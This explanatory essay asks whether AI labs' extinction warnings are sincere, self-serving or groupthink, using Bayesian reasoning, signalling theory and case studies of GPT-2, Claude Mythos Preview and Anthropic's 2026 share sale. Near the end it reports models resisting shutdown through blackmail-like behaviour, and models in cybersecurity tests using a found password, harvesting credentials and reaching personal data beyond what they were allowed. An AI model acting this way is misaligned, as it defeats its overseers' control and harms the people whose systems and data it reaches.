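# Do AI extinction warnings serve the industry or reflect groupthink?

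## What do the critics of extinction warnings claim?

Some of the companies that build the most capable AI systems also warn that those systems could kill everyone. Critics distrust these warnings for different reasons. Some argue that the companies are acting out of self-interest, because the warnings make their products look powerful, invite laws that would hold back competitors, or draw attention away from damage that AI already does. Others accept that the people giving the warnings are sincere, but argue that they belong to a small community whose members have convinced one another of the danger. Specialists had argued about this for years before September 2026, when a resignation at the AI company Anthropic brought the debate to the general public.

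On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he had left Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. He had spent three years there and at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and he wrote that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". (Superintelligence means an AI system far more capable than any human.) Coxon thought the companies' safety work was too weak for the competitive pressure around it, and that private companies should not make such decisions alone. He did not call the safety work fake, as Stanciuc (2026) pointed out in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*.

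Coxon also wrote that the people who build AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before the decade is out, and that this was no "marketing stunt". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (alignment is the work of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend), replied that Coxon was correct. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, and added that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence. Samuel Marks, another team lead there, wrote that more senior employees were more concerned, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). The chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that he agreed with Coxon more than he disagreed, according to *I Agree With Jacob* (2026) by the blogger paddo.

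Coxon's post passed 100 million views within days. Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell", and Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a ban on superintelligence. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, notes that Jan Leike had left OpenAI in May 2024 with a very similar message and reached 6.1 million views. Lichtenberg attributes the difference partly to public anger about data centres, which had grown a great deal since 2024, and partly to what the scholars Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade, in which a belief comes to seem plausible because people keep hearing it. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so the size of Coxon's audience isn't evidence for either side.

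Hubinger's post divided people more sharply than Coxon's. Anthropic was weeks away from going public at a valuation that might reach $2 trillion, and according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, many saw the post as either a communications gaffe or calculated fear marketing. The Information's *Why An Anthropic Researcher's Terminator-Style Warning Caught Fire* leaned towards the first explanation, reporting that the post might complicate the share sale. Telling investors that the firm has no plan for its worst hazard is an odd way to sell shares, but the company soon told them something similar. Its prospectus warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing* (2026). That passage is poor evidence of either a sales pitch or a confession, because US law requires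 companies to disclose serious risks to investors, and those that omit them risk lawsuits.

The sale went ahead in November. Nolan (2026) reported in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* that Anthropic's market value was about $1.76 trillion at the end of the first day and later fell towards $1 trillion. Those figures fit both readings of the post, since nobody knows what investors would have paid if Hubinger had kept quiet.

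### Who is warning, and of what

Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent and severe loss of human control over the future. The term therefore includes futures in which people survive but no longer decide anything. Surveys often combine the two outcomes. Grace and colleagues, for example, asked AI researchers about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species" (quoted in Alexander, 2026, *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*).

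An extinction estimate is the probability that a person gives to AI causing human extinction. People in the field have called it p(doom), short for the probability of doom, since around 2010, according to Goedecke's *They really do think AI might kill everyone*. The figures are often not comparable, though they look it. Hubinger's "more than 10%" refers to the death of all humans within the next ten years. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for work that underlies today's AI, has given 10% to 20% for human extinction, a figure usually quoted without a time frame. Amodei's 25% is the chance that things go "really, really badly", which could include outcomes well short of extinction. Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who joined its board that same week, gave a conditional forecast that humanity will permanently lose control if someone builds superintelligence without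 better alignment. Elsewhere he wrote of a "meaningful risk" of losing control in the very near term but gave no number, as Chivers (2026) reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*.

Axios observes that inside a lab, a 10% estimate can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about something without precedent, but people outside hear it as they would hear a one-in-ten chance that their plane will crash.

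The frontier labs, or labs for short, are the companies that train the most capable models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The safety community is a looser group of researchers, funders and writers whose main concern is existential risk from AI. Much of it grew out of two movements, the rationalist community and effective altruism. The rationalist community formed around the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky and the online forum LessWrong, where members try to reason more clearly and put probabilities on their beliefs. Yudkowsky has argued in papers since at least 2008 that a superintelligent AI could destroy all human life. Effective altruism is a philanthropic movement whose members use evidence and reason to look for ways to do the most good, and many came to rank AI among the most neglected dangers.

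The safety community and the labs overlap, which is the source of much of the suspicion on all sides. Nolan reports that seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, mainly because they thought OpenAI's leaders took safety too lightly, and that most of their early hires came from the safety community. In the spring of 2026, a former Anthropic security engineer spoke at a gathering in Berkeley where content creators took advice on how to tell the public that rogue AI could wipe out humankind (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). But the community and the labs are no longer allies. On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, more than 100 protesters, including Coxon, stood outside its headquarters. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic the company most likely "to get everyone killed".

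The best-known joint warning dates from May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published a single sentence saying that "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside risks such as "pandemics and nuclear war". The chief executives of the three labs named above, Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis, signed it. So did Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, and Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who wrote the standard AI textbook. Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) also lists professors from Chinese universities and notes that Meta's leaders had not signed. Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* includes Bill Gates, the climate campaigner Bill McKibben and a member of the US Congress among the signatories. People can cite the executives as evidence that the statement is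 an industry document, or the academics as evidence that it isn't. The sentence gives no probability or date, so people with very different estimates of extinction risk could sign it.

### The four accusations

The hype claim is that labs talk of extinction to make their products look powerful. Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (Seymour, 2026) argues that insiders who warn that their products could wipe out humanity are telling the world that their own work is supremely important and calls for unprecedented investment. This could be true even if executives never agreed to lie, because an investor who hears that a machine might outwit humanity will conclude that it can probably handle a company's accounts. People also tend to be less skeptical of a warning than of an advertisement that makes the same boast, because a warning sounds like an admission against the speaker's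 interest. Critics who share Seymour's view can also cite a commercial about asking "hard questions" that Anthropic ran in July 2026, which hinted at human extinction, as Landymore (2026) reported in *New Anthropic Ad Implies AI Could Kill Us All*.

Critics also claim that labs talk of extinction to persuade legislators, more than customers, and so obtain rules that shut out competitors. This would be regulatory capture, in which regulation comes to serve the regulated industry rather than the public. The journalist Tenbarge (2026), in *I don't believe AI will kill us all*, calls apocalyptic talk a "tried-and-true way" to build market hype and steer regulation. The computer scientist Andrew Ng and the investor David Sacks have made similar charges. The strongest version of the argument is that a company worth a trillion dollars can easily afford to test every model or hold a licence, while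 the cost may bankrupt a start-up. Extinction is also a uniquely convenient danger to invoke, because almost any restriction seems minor by comparison, including a ban on models that anyone can download and run.

Some critics claim that talk of extinction distracts from the harms AI does now. On the day the 2023 statement appeared, Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, wrote that the "AI bros" shout "Look a monster!" so that nobody will look at their data theft, energy use and biased systems (quoted in Goudarzi, 2023). Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, repeated the claim after Coxon's resignation, naming data centres and AI weapons as the neglected harms. A milder version may be harder to answer. Jack Stilgoe, a science policy scholar cited by Ball (2026) in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction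 from its real problems*, says that existential claims can serve as a convenient smokescreen "whether intentionally or not". Legislatures have limited time, and if they spend it on superintelligence they will not spend it on fraud or deepfakes.

The last claim is that high extinction estimates reflect groupthink, spreading by deference and selection within a small community. Deference means adopting another person's estimate because of who that person is, without checking the reasons. A selection effect is a distortion that arises when people who already hold a view are more likely to join the group, stay in it, or be reached by a survey. The political communication scholar Karpf (2026) makes this accusation in *The A.I. Industry will never rein itself in*, but insists that lab staff believe what they say. The computer scientist Newport makes a similar argument in *Anthropic Just Threatened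 to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*. He traces the labs' pursuit of risky AI agents to a Silicon Valley ideology of technological salvation, though he offers this as a guess. The charge matters because agreement is weaker evidence when the estimates aren't independent. If ninety-nine of a hundred researchers took a 10% risk estimate from people they admire, their agreement is closer to one researcher's opinion than to a hundred separate estimates.

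Critics often make these accusations together, sometimes in a single sentence, but they are hard to reconcile. The hype, capture and distraction claims concern why the labs issue warnings or what happens when they do, while the groupthink claim concerns how people came to believe something. An executive who privately thinks extinction is nonsense but says otherwise to raise the share price is not a victim of groupthink, so a critic can't consistently accuse the same person of both insincere hype and groupthink.

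The more careful critics separate motive from effect. Karpf calls marketing hype a by-product of sincere warnings. Ball thinks Coxon and Hubinger acted in good faith, but still says that alarmism can turn into "a kind of salesmanship". Ball's later essay, *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, suggests that the industry spent years cultivating a myth of its own genius and now seems to believe it. The warnings would then be sincere but commercial in origin. That possibility is awkward for both sides, because evidence that lab staff are truly frightened would not count against it.

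The claims about hype and regulatory capture are also in tension. The warnings are supposed to convince investors that the product can do anything and legislators that the state must restrain it. A lab might hope for rules just strict enough to hurt smaller rivals, but it can't control what frightened politicians do. Sanders responded to the warnings by proposing a ban on superintelligence, which a company trying to sell AI would be unlikely to want.

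Alexander rejects the hype, capture and distraction stories. He argues that experts without ties to the big companies are just as worried, that the labs' leaders said the same things before they had labs, and that the alleged plots would be "incredibly dumb". His reply is much weaker against the groupthink claim. The leaders would also have held their views for a long time if they had absorbed them from a community early on, and Alexander is himself one of the best-known writers in the rationalist community. The worry among experts without company ties counts against groupthink only to the extent that those experts reached their estimates independently.

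### Sincerity, benefit and accuracy

Much of the dispute comes from treating three questions as one: whether the speaker believes the warning, whether the speaker gains from it, and whether the estimate behind it is too high. An answer to one rarely settles another, and participants have given nearly every combination of answers.

Tenbarge claims that the labs profit from warnings they don't believe, about a danger that is made up. Karpf agrees that the labs profit and that the danger is exaggerated, but he thinks they believe their warnings. Surgeons have similarly charged for operations they honestly recommended but that later trials found to be useless. Ball accuses Coxon of neither insincerity nor seeking profit. Coxon was truly worried, and Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that he quit before any of his Anthropic shares vested. But when CNN asked him how extinction would come about, he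 pointed to a recent, widely reported hacking incident, an answer that didn't impress Ball. The right-wing Daily Wire made much the same complaint and also wondered whether Coxon had an ulterior motive, but his failure to explain his fear doesn't imply one, since he may not have thought it through.

Critics of the labs tend to overlook that a self-serving warning can still be correct. A roofer who tells every customer that the roof needs replacing will sometimes be right. If an executive played up extinction purely to raise money, that would be a good reason to stop trusting the executive, but it would not change the size of the risk. The labs' own staff would presumably say that they believe the warning, that their employer may well benefit from a reputation for candour, and that the estimate of the risk is about right.

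"Too high" has to mean higher than the evidence and arguments available at the time support, because events won't easily settle whether an estimate was right. If humanity is alive and well in 2036, that won't show that a 10% estimate was wrong, since a 10% estimate implies a 90% chance of survival. The only way to check such a number in advance is to look at how the person arrived at it. Ball complains that, in all the coverage of Hubinger's post, no one seemed curious about that.

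## How much does a speaker's interest count against a warning?

Someone who dismisses extinction warnings because AI companies profit from them seems to commit the genetic fallacy, the mistake of rejecting a claim because of where it came from. The tobacco industry used this fallacy deliberately when Western countries considered banning smoking in public. It was quick to point out that Nazi Germany had been the first country to pass such a ban, according to *Why the Genetic Fallacy is Not a Fallacy* (Blog of the APA, 2021). Hitler's dislike of cigarettes has no bearing on whether they cause cancer.

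People also make the mistake of treating a speaker's sacrifice as proof that the speaker is right. The philosopher Klement (2002), in *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?*, imagines a politician who takes a position on gun control only because her constituents would not elect her otherwise. Her motive doesn't make the position wrong. If the position had lost her campaign donations, we might admire her courage, but that wouldn't make it right either. Similarly, a researcher who resigns over a warning may still be mistaken.

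Klement thinks a belief's origin is sometimes relevant to whether it is true. If I believe the cat is on the mat because I am looking at it in daylight from a few feet away, that origin makes my belief probably true. It is much harder to argue that a belief is false because it has a bad origin. A magic eight-ball, a toy that answers yes-or-no questions at random, is right about half the time, so its answer gives us no reason to believe the opposite. Only a source that is wrong more often than right would give us that reason, and such sources are rare. A profit motive can therefore cancel the support a warning would otherwise give, but that only takes us back to what we thought before we heard it.

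Extinction estimates complicate this a little because they are numbers. If a speaker gains from giving a high number, we have some reason to think an honest one would be lower, though we don't know by how much.

### Judging the speaker when you can't judge the argument

Most people can't check the technical case for or against existential risk, so they have to decide whom to trust. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asked how a layperson can choose between two experts who contradict each other. He lists five things the layperson can look at:

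- the arguments that the experts give for their own views and against each other's
- how many other experts agree with each of them
- what other experts think of their competence, including their formal credentials
- their interests and biases
- their past record

Most of these are of limited help with AI. Goldman counts it as a sign of expertise when one side answers every objection and the other doesn't, but a skilled debater can also look well informed. Eminent computer scientists are on both sides. Goldman argues that extra experts add nothing if they merely copied the first, though Coady disputes this principle in *When experts disagree*.

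Goldman thinks an expert's past record may be the best test. Few people today could work out whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe in April 2130, but anyone there on the day will be able to see whether the astronomers were right. But nobody can build a record of correctly predicting human extinction. We can check smaller forecasts, such as how quickly AI would improve, though a person can be right about those and wrong about extinction.

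Interests are often easier to find out about. They can distort what experts believe as well as what they say, so an expert may be both sincere and biased. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published reports on new cancer drugs. It found that 38% of the reports funded by non-profits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. Without faking anything, the companies may have read ambiguous results generously, or they may have funded only studies of drugs that already looked promising, in which case their favourable reports could be accurate. A reader who knows only who funded a report can't tell which of these happened.

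*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* (2024), a later reply to Goldman, argues that cues like these won't reliably lead a layperson to a better justified judgement. That is a good reason to look at evidence about the danger itself where possible. But people will still judge the warnings by who gives them, and they can do so more or less carefully.

### A worked example

Goldman measures the value of testimony with a likelihood ratio. For a warning, it is:

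**likelihood ratio = probability of the warning if the danger is real ÷ probability of the warning if it is not**

To update a belief, we convert it to odds, multiply by the ratio and convert back. The numbers that follow are illustrative. Suppose a listener is 20% confident that the danger is serious, which is different from estimating a 20% chance of extinction. The odds are 20 to 80, or 0.25.

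An executive whose company benefits from warnings might give one with probability 0.8 if the danger is serious and 0.6 if it isn't. Hearing the warning then multiplies a listener's odds that the danger is serious by 0.8 ÷ 0.6, or about 1.33. If the listener's belief was 20%, the odds rise from 0.25 to 0.33, and the belief rises to 25%.

Suppose the same listener hears from an employee who gives up equity, a stake in the company, to warn. Few people would do that, so the probability of a warning might be 0.5 if the danger is serious and 0.1 if it isn't. The ratio is 5, so the odds rise to 1.25 and the belief to about 56%. The employee is less likely than the executive to speak up about a real danger, but far less likely to raise a false alarm, which makes the warning more persuasive.

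If the executive is equally likely to give the warning whether or not the danger is real, the ratio is 1 and the belief stays at 20%. It should fall below 20% only if the executive is more likely to warn when there is no danger. A profit motive doesn't usually have that effect, but it could. A company with a dangerous product might hide the danger, as tobacco companies did, while one with a harmless product might feel free to boast that it was dangerous. A critic who treats the warnings as evidence of safety needs an explanation like this.

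The executive's silence is also evidence. On the same numbers, the executive stays quiet with probability 0.2 if the danger is serious and 0.4 if it isn't, so silence should lower the listener's belief that the danger is serious to about 11%. Critics who think warnings are free advertising should therefore be somewhat less worried about the danger when a lab stops giving them.

### Cheap talk and costly signals

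Economists use the term cheap talk for statements that a speaker can make without expense or penalty and that the listener can't verify. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) sets out the standard model, in which a speaker knows something a listener needs to know, but the two want somewhat different responses to it. Crawford and Sobel show that the speaker will reveal only a rough range, and that talk can convey more when the two want more similar things.

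Wolitzky (2024) works through a simple version in *Lecture 4* of an MIT economics course. In it, the level of risk is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The public wants its response to match the risk, while the speaker wants a response that is higher by a fixed amount, b. The public knows this, so it can't trust an exact figure. The speaker can credibly name only an interval, and each interval has to be 4b longer than the one below it. If b is 0.1, only two intervals fit, from 0 to 0.3 and from 0.3 to 1, so the speaker can convey only "low" or "high". If b is 0.25 or more, even two intervals won't fit, and the public should ignore the speaker.

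On this model, we shouldn't take Amodei's 25% as a precise measurement, but his choice of a high number may still be informative. How informative it is depends on how far his interests differ from the public's. They can't differ completely, because he would presumably die in the catastrophe too. But if an executive only wants investors to buy shares, whatever the truth, they can learn nothing from his talk alone. Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* treats cheap talk as one extreme and verifiable claims as the other. Real companies fall somewhere in between, since they can suffer for lying.

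A costly signal can be more convincing, but only if it costs less for people who have the quality being signaled. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence 1973) gives the classic example. Some workers are worth 1 to an employer and others are worth 2, but the employer can't tell them apart. A unit of education costs the less productive workers 1 in money and effort, and the more productive workers half as much. The employer offers a wage of 2 to anyone with 1.5 units of education and a wage of 1 to everyone else. The more productive workers will study, because 2 − 0.75 leaves them with 1.25, which is more than the wage of 1. The others won't, because 2 − 1.5 would leave them with only 0.5. The diploma therefore separates the two groups even if the course taught them nothing, but it wouldn't if education cost both groups the same.

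A large sacrifice doesn't by itself show that a warning is sincere. Giving up shares costs a frightened employee and a cynical one the same amount of money, but the frightened employee also finds it painful to stay, and Spence counts psychic costs along with financial ones. A resignation is weaker evidence of sincerity if the employee had a better offer elsewhere or expected fame to make up for the loss, because then a cynic might have left too.

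Courts use a similar idea. US courts generally exclude hearsay, or second-hand testimony about what someone said outside court. But the *Federal Rules of Evidence* make an exception for a statement so damaging to the speaker that a reasonable person would have made it "only if the person believed it to be true". The U.S. Supreme Court limited this exception in *Williamson v. United States* (1994). Police had found 19 kilograms of cocaine in a car Reginald Harris was driving. Harris admitted to transporting it but said it belonged to a man named Williamson. The Court ruled that the exception covers only the parts of a confession that damage the speaker. It noted that mixing falsehood with self-damaging truth is a very effective way to lie, and Harris might have got a shorter sentence by blaming someone more important.

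Lab leaders sometimes warn that AI could kill everyone and claim that careful people like themselves should therefore build it first. Even if the warning hurts the company, that is no reason to believe the second claim, which helps it. The warning itself is a statement against interest only if it puts off customers and investors, and people who call the warnings hype say they attract both.

### Sincere people can be wrong

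The hearsay exception is about what a speaker believes. The committee behind the federal rule went further and assumed, as quoted in a New Jersey Courts report, that people don't make damaging statements "unless satisfied for good reasons that they are true". The assumption is reasonable for a confession like Harris's, because he knew what was in the suitcases. Lab employees may know things about their models that outsiders don't, but their warnings are predictions about events they haven't observed.

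People have made sacrifices for forecasts that turned out to be false. The radio preacher Harold Camping predicted that the rapture would occur on 21 May 2011 and that the world would end that October, as Religioscope's *Apocalypticism experiment finds believers forego economic incentives in their end times beliefs* (2013) recounts. In *The economics of faith*, Augenblick, Cunha and colleagues (2016) offered members of a group that expected the end on that May date prizes payable before and after it. People pretending to believe would have had good reason to take a larger sum after the date, while true believers would have had little use for it. The group held "extreme, sincere beliefs" that did not respond to changes in the prizes, according to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The demand for religious beliefs and the economics of faith* (2016). The date passed and nothing happened,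 which shows that people can pass a demanding test of sincerity and still be wrong, though it has no bearing on whether AI is dangerous.

The figure of 0.1 in the worked example depends on how often an employee would sincerely believe in a danger that isn't real. If only believers give up equity to warn, and half of them do, then the figures of 0.5 and 0.1 imply that an employee is certain to believe in a real danger and has a one-in-five chance of believing in an unreal one. But if the employee belongs to a community where nine in ten people would believe in the danger even if it were unreal, the probability of a false alarm rises from 0.1 to 0.45. The same sacrifice by an equally sincere employee then raises the listener's estimate of the danger from 20% to only about 22%.

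Resignations and forfeited shares are therefore good evidence against the hype claim but weak evidence against the groupthink claim. They might even help a mistaken belief spread. Henrich, in *Evolution of costly displays*, argues that religious rituals that demand personal sacrifice pass on commitment to the beliefs behind them, and a widely admired resignation could have a similar effect.

### Reassurance deserves the same discount

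Many people would gain if the public dismissed the risk, including investors in AI companies and executives whose products would be delayed by strict rules, because those rules might cost them money. Suppose an investor would call the danger overblown with probability 0.9 if it isn't serious and 0.7 if it is. Hearing the investor say so should lower a listener's belief that the danger is serious from 20% to about 16%, roughly as much as the executive's warning raised it. The investor would therefore warn of the danger with probability 0.3 if it is serious and 0.1 if it isn't, and a warning should raise the listener's belief from 20% to about 43%.

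It isn't obvious whether extinction warnings serve a lab's interests, since they may provoke harsh laws or drive away talented staff. Anyone who discounts the warnings as self-serving is assuming that the benefits to the lab outweigh these risks. The lab also has an interest in telling regulators that its safety measures are adequate, so a critic who distrusts its warnings should be at least as skeptical of those assurances.

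Goldman points out that a whole research community may exaggerate the strength of its evidence to attract funding, especially when it competes with neighbouring fields. That could be true of the safety community, which raises money to study existential risk, and equally of researchers who study AI's present harms.

In the model from Krishna and Morgan's *A model of expertise* (2001), a decision maker never benefits from consulting a second expert biased in the same direction as the first, but always benefits if the second is biased in the opposite direction. Consulting a second lab executive may therefore add little. It is more useful to hear from a lab critic, or from an investor who would gain if the risk turned out to be small.

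### What each accusation predicts

The likelihood ratio also applies to the accusations, so an observation supports an accusation only if it is more probable when the accusation is true than when it is false. The risk disclosure in Anthropic's prospectus doesn't meet this condition, because the law requires it in either case.

| Accusation | Would favour it | Would count against it |
|---|---|---|
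| Hype | Labs warn more when they are selling products or raising money. Their leaders are calmer in private. Buyers and investors who hear the warnings value the products more. | Lab leaders gave the same warnings before they had anything to sell. They are just as worried in private. The warnings put off buyers, investors or recruits. |
| Capture | Labs cite extinction when they lobby for licences or tests that small rivals can't afford. They resist rules that apply only to large companies. | Labs support rules that exempt small developers, or they oppose binding safety rules altogether. |
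| Distraction | People who read about extinction become less concerned about present harms. Legislators who take up extinction drop bills on fraud or bias. | Concern about both rises together. The same legislators act on both. |
| Groupthink | Members adopt the estimates of people they admire and can't give reasons of their own. Outsiders who study the same arguments arrive at much lower figures. | Outsiders reach high estimates independently. Members disagree openly and revise their estimates when the evidence changes. |

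For the first three accusations, evidence about motive may not settle the question of effect, or vice versa. An experiment might show that extinction warnings make people more willing to buy an AI product, but it wouldn't show that executives give the warnings for that reason. Private messages could establish what the motive was without showing whether the warnings help sales. The distraction claim is mostly about effects, so early statements by lab leaders are weak evidence for or against it.

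The same evidence can weaken one accusation and strengthen another. If a lab warned of extinction and then fought every binding safety rule, it would be hard to argue that the lab wanted regulation to shut out competitors. But the warning would look more like hype, since a company that feared its own product would probably welcome some restraint. The lab could reply that it objected to badly written rules, or that a national law would give the lead to less careful foreign rivals. We could test that reply by checking whether the lab ever proposed stricter rules that would bind everyone, including itself.

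The groupthink claim is the hardest to test, because community members who agree may have copied one another or may have understood the same good argument. A gap between members' and outsiders' estimates of the risk doesn't settle the question either. People who find the arguments convincing are more likely to join, so the gap would appear even if the arguments were sound. A more revealing test would be to have people with no ties to the community study the arguments in detail and see whether their estimates move towards the community's.

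## Does talk of extinction help labs sell products and raise money?

For the hype claim to hold, people who hear an extinction warning must conclude that a machine powerful enough to destroy humanity can also do valuable work, and so is worth paying for. They must also see a company that admits the danger as more responsible than its rivals, and prefer to buy from it.

Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, described something similar in 2021, coining the word "criti-hype" for criticism that relies on an industry's hype and spreads it. Belshaw, in *Criti-hype, a term I find both absurd and ugly-cute, like a pug*, cites an example from the writer Cory Doctorow, who mocks the "mind-control ray" that Mark Zuckerberg keeps selling to investors. Doctorow means the exaggerated claim that Meta's technology is extremely good at making people buy things. A critic who warns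 that Meta can control minds is repeating the claim that investors are betting on.

Vinsel was complaining about critics. Scherer makes much the same complaint in *The Real AI Threat is the Bubble, not the Apocalypse*, arguing that even opponents of the tech industry have absorbed its core story. His main example is Bernie Sanders, who has warned of an existential threat and of 97 million lost jobs, a figure his staff got by asking ChatGPT. But people now aim the accusation mostly at the companies. A Vice podcast episode about Vinsel's essay applied it to AI, joking that people tell you a technology could ruin us all "when they're selling something".

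Serazio (2026), a communication scholar at Boston College, makes the most careful case that talk of extinction helps sell AI. In *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*, he argues that the most valuable companies in history need to be selling the most powerful technologies in history, and that nothing sounds more powerful than a technology that could cause extinction. He accepts that the risk may be real and that the people warning of it may be sincere.

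In *Selling You The End Of The World*, the technology writer Karl Bode traces the warnings to engineers who scared themselves with their own "card tricks" and to executives who want their software to seem more capable than it is. He thinks a widely reported Anthropic post about the risk of losing control was free marketing ahead of a share sale, because it made the company look powerful and ethical. He also sees a benefit that other critics miss, which is that people are less likely to blame a company for building a faulty product if they imagine that a rogue mind caused the accident.

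Ball, who blames the warnings on the industry's myth of its own genius, describes a BBC interview in which Hinton called Hubinger's estimate "not unreasonable" and the presenter replied, "Wow. Oh my god." People who are that shocked are unlikely to check whether the product works.

There is some evidence that warnings make a company look responsible. When Coxon resigned, Fortune (2026) noted that Anthropic had long presented itself as the lab most concerned with safety and had largely avoided public rebukes, most of which were directed at OpenAI.

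The inference from power to commercial value is weaker, because dangerous things aren't always useful. Asbestos, for example, isn't worth more to buyers because it causes cancer. Critics could reply that an AI would need planning and ingenuity to wipe us out, and employers do pay for those abilities. But the warnings are mostly about systems that don't exist yet. According to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*, Hubinger stressed that the risk from current models was low and was worried about superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build ever more capable successors. A company that wants accounting software next month can learn almost nothing from that concern.

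Investors may learn more from extinction talk than customers do, because the price of a share depends on profits many years away. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's prospectus to mean that recursive self-improvement is its core business plan, and that Anthropic will lose to rivals without it. If he is right, Anthropic is asking shareholders to finance the process that frightens Hubinger. So extinction talk probably has a better chance of selling shares than subscriptions.

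### GPT-2: a warning that came too early

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could continue almost any opening sentence with several paragraphs of fairly coherent prose. OpenAI published a technical paper and a small version of the model but held back the full one, saying that people might use it to write fake news, impersonate others or produce spam. The announcement had nothing to do with extinction, but news outlets soon ran headlines calling GPT-2 too dangerous to release, and Anima Anandkumar, a machine learning researcher at Nvidia, accused OpenAI of hype and fearmongering.

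OpenAI released larger versions of GPT-2 over the following months and the full model in November. By then, two graduate students from Brown University had built and published their own copy, using about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. A group at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda, and researchers at Cornell found that readers considered its articles fairly credible. But OpenAI reported that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Fake articles and automated spam became serious problems only with later, much better models.

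OpenAI had no product to sell in February 2019, but it would soon need money. It set up a for-profit arm in March and received $1 billion from Microsoft in July. The timing fits the claim that the warning was hype, but it doesn't show whether the publicity influenced Microsoft or whether OpenAI wanted it to. Amodei, then at OpenAI, co-wrote the GPT-2 paper. Alexander describes him in those years as anxious to the point of paranoia and constantly insisting that the company's work was too dangerous to release. If so, at least one of the people behind the decision to hold back GPT-2 probably believed it was dangerous.

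### Claude Mythos Preview: danger that customers could use

In April 2026 Anthropic withheld a model for a different reason, saying that Claude Mythos Preview had capabilities that could reshape cybersecurity (Anthropic, 2026). It announced Project Glasswing, a joint effort with Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and others to secure the world's most critical software. *Five Reasons Anthropic Kept Its Cybersecurity Breakthrough Invite-Only* (Carvão, 2026) recounts the company's claim that the model had already identified thousands of significant vulnerabilities across major operating systems and web browsers. Anthropic offered $100 million in credits for using the model.

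Anthropic did not put Mythos Preview on general sale and announced no plans to. It did publish a 244-page model card, which describes the model's abilities and risks. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reports that Anthropic had never before published a model card for a model that customers couldn't buy.

This case fits the hype claim better than any extinction warning does, because the dangerous ability is also the useful one. A model that can find security flaws for a criminal can also find them for a bank, which has an immediate reason to want it. Restricting access may also have made the model more desirable. The credits were an expense, but they also let some of the world's largest companies try the model for free. Piracy Monitor's *AI Platforms* quotes Anthropic as saying that the new capabilities were another reason for the US and its allies to keep "a decisive lead in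 AI technology". As an American AI company, Anthropic would benefit if policymakers agreed.

The warning could suit Anthropic and still be accurate. Anthropic supplied the figure of thousands of vulnerabilities, but its partners make much of the affected software, and Google and Microsoft sell competing AI models, so they were well placed to contradict a false claim. In *AI Doomsday Panic Is Completely Out Of Control*, Bode (2026) calls the idea of mass extinction by software "completely unsubstantiated", but he accepts that automated hacking has reached a frightening speed and scale and considers that part of the fear "broadly authentic".

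Anthropic later had to report that four of its own models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests, according to *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026). One model used a password it had found to get administrator access, then collected more credentials, changed system settings and accessed an individual's personal information. Anthropic said it had found no evidence that the models were pursuing goals beyond their assigned tasks. The incidents don't confirm the number of vulnerabilities, but they show that current models can break into real systems. In that respect, the April warning has held up much better than the one about GPT-2.

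Anthropic has since created three tiers of access to its most capable models, including Claude Mythos 5.1, and security teams apply for the tier that suits their work. This may be both sensible caution and a good way to sell to security departments. Being right about hacking has presumably made the lab's other warnings more credible. But evidence that a model can break into a server is only weak evidence that one could kill everyone, which would require far greater capabilities.

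### What Anthropic told investors

If extinction talk raises money, we would expect Anthropic to use it when selling shares. Its prospectus, published on 26 October 2026, contains more than 90 pages of risks. Mills reports that the risk section runs to about 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's, and that no company in modern history had gone to such existential extremes. Anthropic wrote that AI models, its own among them, had behaved in ways resembling blackmail, including attempts to resist shutdown. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company also acknowledged that people "within our organization" share the concern about existential risk. Anthropic warned that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from a catastrophe.

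Companies going public commonly list a wide range of risks, as the finance professor Jay Ritter points out in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* (2026), so the length of the section is less telling than it may seem. Many of Anthropic's risks are ordinary, such as having to pay for computing capacity it doesn't end up needing. Mowshowitz found that the prospectus mentions existential risk only briefly and plays down the danger "quite a lot". He thinks the company wanted to claim a grand mission while sounding as much like a normal business as possible. Mowshowitz is himself very worried about extinction, so he may have expected more on the subject than most readers would.

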